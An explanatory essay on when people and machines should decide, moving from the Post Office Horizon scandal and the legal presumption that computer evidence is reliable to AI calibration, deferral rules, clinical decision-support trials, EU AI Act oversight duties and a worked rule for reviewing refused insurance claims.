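From 1999 the Post Office rolled out Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The courts overturned some convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024.

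The law made Horizon hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in court to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law, that prosecutions of sub-postmasters might fail on these technical requirements. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing section 69.

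After the repeal, courts in England and Wales applied an older presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary (quoted in Green, *Computer says guilty*, 2023). The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the accused can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the software must prove that it worked.

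The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but in practice the accused must first produce evidence that the system is at fault. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that this evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A sub-postmaster needed Horizon's records to show that there was a problem, but had to show one before a court would take the request for records seriously. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers asked for more Horizon data and did not get all of it. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

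Computers usually work, but that isn't enough to justify the presumption, because most of the shortfalls a reliable system reports can still be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 branches, that the software creates a large false shortfall in 50 of them in a year, and that 20 sub-postmasters steal. The system's records are correct for 99.5% of the branches, but 50 of the 70 shortfalls it reports, or 71%, are false, and only reported shortfalls lead to an accusation.

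The rise in convictions was a sign that something might be wrong. Mayer Brown counts 90 in the 11 years before 1999, or about 8 a year, and most of those came after Horizon was first used in 1996. Afterwards there were more than 50 a year. The rise did not prove that Horizon was faulty, since a better accounting system could have caught more thieves, but it was a strong reason to ask someone outside the Post Office and Fujitsu to check.

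### Where reform stands in 2026

The presumption still appears to be in force. When the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025, it said that any reform should cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device only records. It put text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts in the second group. Including breathalysers is odd, because they calculate their results from a sensor's signal. There may be good reasons to treat them differently, such as the large number of drink-driving cases, but those reasons are unrelated to the distinction between generating and recording.

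In early 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti tried to abolish the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her text, as given in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or no one reasonably could. Otherwise the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Prosecutors would therefore have had to prove reliability only where there was a real dispute, which answers the main objection to bringing back section 69, that they would have to prove it for every text message and email.

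She withdrew the amendment on March 10, and the bill became law on May 8 (UK Parliament, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, told the House that he thought the minister wanted to act instead through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He added that France, Germany and India, among other countries, had stricter requirements for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of bringing the issue to its "logical conclusion".

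Procedural rules may not be able to go that far. According to the minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), members agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so the same limit may well apply. The minutes list no item on computer evidence.

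New rules could still help a lot without abolishing the presumption. They could require a prosecutor who relies on software to hand over its fault reports, its record of changes and any similar complaints, without waiting for the accused to show that something went wrong. Automatic disclosure would directly answer a question Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament, about how people could contest a result without proper access to the system behind it. Civil courts would need a similar rule, because someone can lose a home or a business over a false debt without facing a criminal charge.

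### What to provide before anything fails

The first provision is a fault signal that lets people tell a "no" from a missing reading. The machine should regularly confirm that it is working, and the person who would have to take over should get an alert when a confirmation doesn't arrive. This would catch a camera that is off, but not a microphone mix-up or an accounting bug, because the machine still seems to be working. Finding those faults requires test cases with known answers and someone who watches for strange patterns, such as a sudden rise in accusations.

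The person who takes over when the machine fails needs a view of the event, permission to decide without the machine, and regular practice doing so to keep their skill. In tennis, chair umpires could call the lines themselves in some practice matches. The rule should also state how sure the umpire must be to make a call rather than order a replay, because an umpire who has to work that out in front of a large crowd will be tempted to choose the replay.

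A designer should also keep the raw camera images, sound recordings or individual transactions, not just the result calculated from them. If BBG Sports kept the sound from both stump microphones, someone could run the Carey review again with the right one. For accounts, the record has to show every change and who made it, or nobody can tell a sub-postmaster's entry from one made remotely by the supplier. The data should stay available for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decision, in a form an outside expert can read.

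Anyone harmed by a result should be able to contest it before someone who neither runs nor sells the machine. The organisation that holds the records should have to produce them, since it can do so far more cheaply than the person it accuses. It should also pool complaints. Many sub-postmasters later said that Post Office helpline staff had told them nobody else was having problems with Horizon. One person with an unexplained shortfall may well be careless or dishonest, but when hundreds of people in unconnected branches report the same problem, a common cause is a much better explanation.

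The last provision covers decisions made before a fault is found. Every decision since the machine last passed a test is in doubt, so more frequent tests leave fewer decisions in doubt. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, a failed test can put 30,000 of them in doubt when tests are 30 days apart, but only about 42 when tests are hourly.

After a machine proves unreliable, the number of earlier decisions to reopen depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can still undo it. A tennis tournament can reasonably let earlier points stand, because the players have already played on from them. A criminal court has much less reason to let convictions stand, because a wrongful conviction harms an innocent person for as long as it lasts. If a prosecution depended on the unreliable system, the court should overturn the conviction unless the prosecutor can support it with other evidence.

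Britain has not adopted that as a general rule. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also had faults. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture convictions, and that the government had agreed to pay compensation. But the 2024 Act does not cover these convictions, so each has to go through the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. The first case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

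## Writing the rule for a handoff between a person and an AI system

AI models now check decisions that no camera could, such as whether a prescription suits a patient or whether an insurer should pay for a scan. Whoever sets up such a check still has to choose among override, defer and inform, but the machine's likely error is harder to estimate.

A ball tracker measures a position, so engineers can state its error in millimetres. A learned model, software that derives its rules from examples, has no fixed error of that kind. It may be right on 99% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, and it can make many more mistakes when a hospital buys a different scanner. The answer treated as correct may also be somebody's opinion. If the doctors who labelled the training examples all favoured an unnecessary antibiotic, the model will learn to recommend it, and a test against the same doctors'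 labels will count that as correct.

Many models give a confidence, the estimated probability that an answer is right, instead of a distance from a line. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A designer can then define the margin as a range of confidence and send every case in that range to a person.

### How much a stated confidence is worth

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34% and their accuracy was about 10%. On easy questions they were underconfident. This pattern is awkward for a review system because the cases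 people dispute are usually the hard ones.

Models also differ a lot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated each one's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five did worse than that guesser. One of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came last with 0.367. The score rewards both accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't measure either alone. Stronger models have since replaced most of these, and a buyer would have to test the new ones separately.

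A model can give probabilities that are far too high and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that counted, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Some overconfidence was almost inevitable, because choosing problems that look solvable will bring in many that are harder than they look. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70.

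Inflated probabilities are fairly easy to correct. If answers with a stated confidence of 75% or more have been right 24% of the time, a designer can treat their confidence as 24%. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) describes an adjustment like this that cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 3.3 percentage points without changing any answers.

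No such adjustment helps if a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On images from patients treated for brain tumours, they found no confidence threshold for any model above which at most 5% of answers were wrong, even though they could choose the threshold after seeing the results. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there.

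Some of the models looked much safer when tested on healthy volunteers. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, was wrong on fewer than 5% of the volunteers' images but missed 58% of the patients' images that showed tumour or treatment-related changes. These were fairly small, openly available models, and a purpose-built medical system might do better, but a hospital would still have to test any threshold on the kind of patients it treats.

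The same problem can arise with leading models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on guessing a writer's age. For five of the six, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether the guess was correct.

A model can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. As the researchers degraded the images more severely, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of answers fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, doing so made results worse.

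A designer can add a separate check for unfamiliar cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) measures how far each new case lies from the training data. If the new case is further out than 95% of the training cases, the system treats the chance of error as at least one half, whatever the model's confidence. This would catch a form in an unfamiliar format, but not a change in an insurer's policy that leaves the forms looking the same.

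### Chow's rule and learning to defer

C. K. Chow published an early rule for when a machine should decline to answer in 1957. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral to a person cost *c*. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is therefore cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, or

*p* < 1 − *c*.

If a referral is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the machine should refer every case in which its confidence is below 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question, in which the machine answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and refers the rest. If a referral is at least half as bad as a mistake, the machine never refers anything, because the more likely answer always has a probability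 of at least 50%.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. The rule also uses the same referral cost for every case, although an image too blurred for the model may also be too blurred for the radiologist.

Learning to defer drops that second assumption. The system estimates how likely the person is to be right on each case, and refers the case to them if that probability is at least as high as the model's own. The same comparison set the width of the band for tennis officials, but here it is made for each case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains the standard training method, which dates from 2020. The model gets "defer" as an extra possible answer. Training pushes the model toward the correct answer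 on every example, and also toward "defer" on examples that the human expert got right. This requires past cases that record both the expert's answer and the correct one.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases of three types.

| Type of case | Number | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 98% | 95% |
| Poor-quality records | 200 | 70% | 65% |
| Patient's history matters | 200 | 85% | 95% |

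The model alone would make 102 mistakes and the person alone 110. With *c* at 0.2 and a well-calibrated model, Chow's rule refers the cases with poor records to the person, and the total rises to 112 because the person is even worse than the model at those. Learning to defer instead refers the 200 cases in which the patient's history matters, and the total falls to 82. But if the model's confidence in its answers to those cases were 97%, the system would not refer them and the total would go back to 102.

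The person's accuracy can change too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A drop that large would make the person in the example slightly worse than the model at every type of case. Mou and colleagues' system, which takes the expert's recent record into account, outperformed standard learning to defer on three tasks, but the experts in those tests were simulated. A real system can check the expert only on the cases it refers, and finding out who was right may take months.

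### A language model that checks clinicians' decisions

The largest field study of a language model reviewing first calls was at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most patients there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in.

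Each time the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool returns one of three colours. Green means no problem was found. Yellow rings a small bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged. In this inform arrangement, the clinician's first call stands unless the clinician changes it, and the colour determines only how hard the advice is to overlook. An earlier version ran only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

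Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The tool also ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results after the first month.

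| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the physicians still found errors in nearly half of the visits.

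In the first month the tool had little effect on treatment errors. Clinicians who could see its warnings ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same rate as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with their peers, and the rate fell to 20%. They also began to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red warning.

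The colours were only a rough guide to quality. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. Errors in the choice of tests hardly varied by colour. Green did not rule out a treatment error, and changing treatment automatically on red would have altered many treatments that the physicians considered acceptable.

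The study's main weakness is that the physicians judged care from notes rather than by seeing patients. The tool encourages clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The physicians also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real benefit, but a shared preference for thorough notes could make the tool appear to improve care when it didn't.

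OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. Patients reported no clear benefit. In a follow-up call about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Only about 40% of patients answered the call, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The typical visit was longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

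### Trials since then

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, which analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though failures were too rare for the trial to rule out a small one.

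Some of the trial's potential benefit may have been lost because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel judged their response to the advice unjustified 72% of the time. If the panel was right, a better way of handling rejected warnings, such as asking for a written reason or a colleague's opinion, would have helped more than better advice.

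*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that tested whether good notes are a fair measure of good care. Community health workers wrote a plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

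Academic doctors who had only the written records saw much more improvement than the physicians who had met the patients. Both groups rated plans for the same 59 patients, chosen mainly because the physicians' ratings were extreme or had changed a lot. The share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision according to the academic doctors, but by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant, according to the physicians. The academic doctors had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. Still, the gap is a good reason to be cautious about Penda's error reductions, which were also based on reading notes.

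The health workers adopted about a third of the model's suggestions. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so their review did little to filter out bad advice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Earlier research had already cast doubt on the idea that a person and a machine will naturally correct each other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations did significantly worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on creative tasks such as writing.

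This comparison is demanding, but it is the right one for an organisation that could let the AI decide alone. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI 90% and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a loss even though the AI has helped the doctor a great deal. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable and people outperform them on fewer tasks.

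Training people to use AI may not be enough to keep poor output from misleading them. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which biased or overconfident output made clinicians less accurate even after they had taken a course on AI. A rule that sends a case to a person should therefore specify what that person will know, and somebody should check whether their decisions improve the result.

### What European law requires

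Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act governs human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which are used where mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and overseers must be aware of the danger of relying on them too much. Under the text reproduced by activemind.legal, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system safely.

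The article gives people the power to reject a result but doesn't specify when they should use it. An organisation could formally comply by appointing an overseer who approves everything, so it still needs a margin, a default and a way to check the overseer's decisions.

The law is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya allows one of them to be the person operating the system. *Article 14 human oversight* includes an exception for police, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception could remove the second check in settings where a false match can lead to an arrest.

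A second check helps much less when the same lookalike can fool both people, as happened in the Mayfield case. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 5% of false matches. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of false matches will pass both checks. But if the second person wrongly confirms 60% of the false matches that fooled the first, 3% will pass both, 12 times as many. "Separately" should therefore mean at least blind verification.

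These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists individually, including biometric identification, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

### Five questions in order

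The order of these questions matters, because an answer can rule out some arrangements before the designer gets to the next one.

1. **Is there a fact that both the person and the machine are trying to get right?** If there is, the designer can test the machine against it, and an override is possible. If the answer is a matter of judgment, the machine can only predict what certain people would decide, so it should inform a person.
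2. **How often is the machine wrong near the boundary, on the cases it will actually receive?** If nobody knows, the machine should run silently until somebody does.
3. **What does the person know that the machine doesn't?** If the answer is nothing, the more accurate of the two should usually decide. Otherwise the person needs a way to record the extra information, and someone has to weigh it.
4. **Which mistake is worse, and can anybody undo it?** The answer determines the margin and the default.
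5. **Who can contest the result, and what will they be able to see?** If the people affected can't see the evidence, the machine should not make a final decision against them.

### A check on refused insurance claims

Suppose a health insurer covers a knee scan only if six weeks of physiotherapy have not helped. A claims handler denies a claim because the file seems to show only four weeks. An AI model then reads the file, finds an earlier letter from the physiotherapist, and gives an 85% probability that the claim meets the condition.

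Whether the patient had six weeks of physiotherapy is a question of fact. Other refusals rest on a judgment, such as that a scan was "not medically necessary", and a person should decide all of those. The handler may also know something that isn't in the file, for example if the clinic said by phone that the patient had missed two sessions. The model may also have misread the letter, which could be about the other knee.

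Refusing a valid claim is usually worse than paying an invalid one. The insurer loses the price of the scan, but a patient who can't afford it may wait months for a diagnosis. Let a mistaken payment cost £1,000, a mistaken refusal £5,000 and a review £100, and let the reviewer be wrong 5% of the time in either direction. If *p* is the probability that the claim is valid, the expected costs in pounds are:

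- paying: 1,000 × (1 − *p*)
- letting the refusal stand: 5,000 × *p*
- sending the claim to a reviewer: 100 + 0.05 × [5,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*)]

Paying is the cheapest option when *p* is above about 71%, letting the refusal stand is the cheapest below about 3%, and a review is the cheapest in between. This is Chow's rule with unequal costs and a fallible reviewer. Rounding the upper limit to 75% gives a little more protection against an overconfident model. The insurer could then adopt this rule:

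1. **Scope.** The model checks every refusal that rests on a fact in the file. It never reviews a decision to pay. A reviewer decides every refusal that rests on medical judgment.
2. **Override.** If the model's calibrated probability that the claim is valid is 75% or more, the insurer pays.
3. **Margin.** If the probability is between 3% and 75%, a reviewer decides. The reviewer also decides, whatever the probability, if the handler has recorded information from outside the file, if the file is unlike those used to test the model, or if the model is unavailable.
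4. **Defer.** If the probability is 3% or less, the refusal stands, subject to the claimant's right to contest it.
5. **Reviewer.** The reviewer is a clinician who had no part in the refusal and whose pay doesn't depend on how many claims the insurer refuses. The reviewer records an opinion before seeing the model's result, then makes a final decision.
6. **Default.** The reviewer upholds a refusal only if at least 83% sure that it was correct. If there is no decision within five working days, the insurer pays.
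7. **Contest.** Any claimant can have a reviewer look at a refusal free of charge. The insurer sends the claimant the reason for it, the file and the passages that the model used. A claimant who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent body.
8. **Audit.** Each year, reviewers examine a random 1,000 of the refusals that stood under clause 4. If more than 20 were wrong, the insurer sends all such cases to reviewers until it has recalibrated the model. It also repeats the test after any change to the model or the policy.

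The 83% in clause 6 follows from treating a mistaken refusal as five times as bad as a mistaken payment. The limit of 20 in clause 8 lets the insurer be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of these refusals are wrong. The audit should also report results separately for each condition and patient group. *OmniMed-Jev* warns that a model can look well calibrated overall while its errors make deferral harmful for under-represented conditions.

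To see what the rule might achieve, suppose that handlers refuse 10,000 claims a year on factual grounds and that 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. The model puts 500 of the claims at 75% or more, and 450 of these are valid. Another 450 are valid among the 2,500 in the margin, and 100 among the 7,000 at 3% or less. The table excludes the audit, which would add about £100,000, and any claims that patients contest.

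| Arrangement | Valid claims still refused | Invalid claims paid | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | £5.0 million |
| A reviewer checks every refusal | 50 | 450 | 10,000 | £1.7 million |
| The rule above | About 123 | About 153 | 2,500 | £1.0 million |

The rule is the cheapest of the three, but it leaves more than twice as many patients with a wrong refusal as a full review would. An insurer that values the harm to those patients at well over £5,000 should lower the 3% limit or review everything.

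The result also depends heavily on the error rate among the 7,000 refusals left to stand without review. If 5% of them were wrong, instead of 1.4%, the rule would cost about £2.3 million, compared with about £1.75 million for reviewing every refusal. The insurer would discover the higher error rate only through the audit or from patients who contested their refusals.
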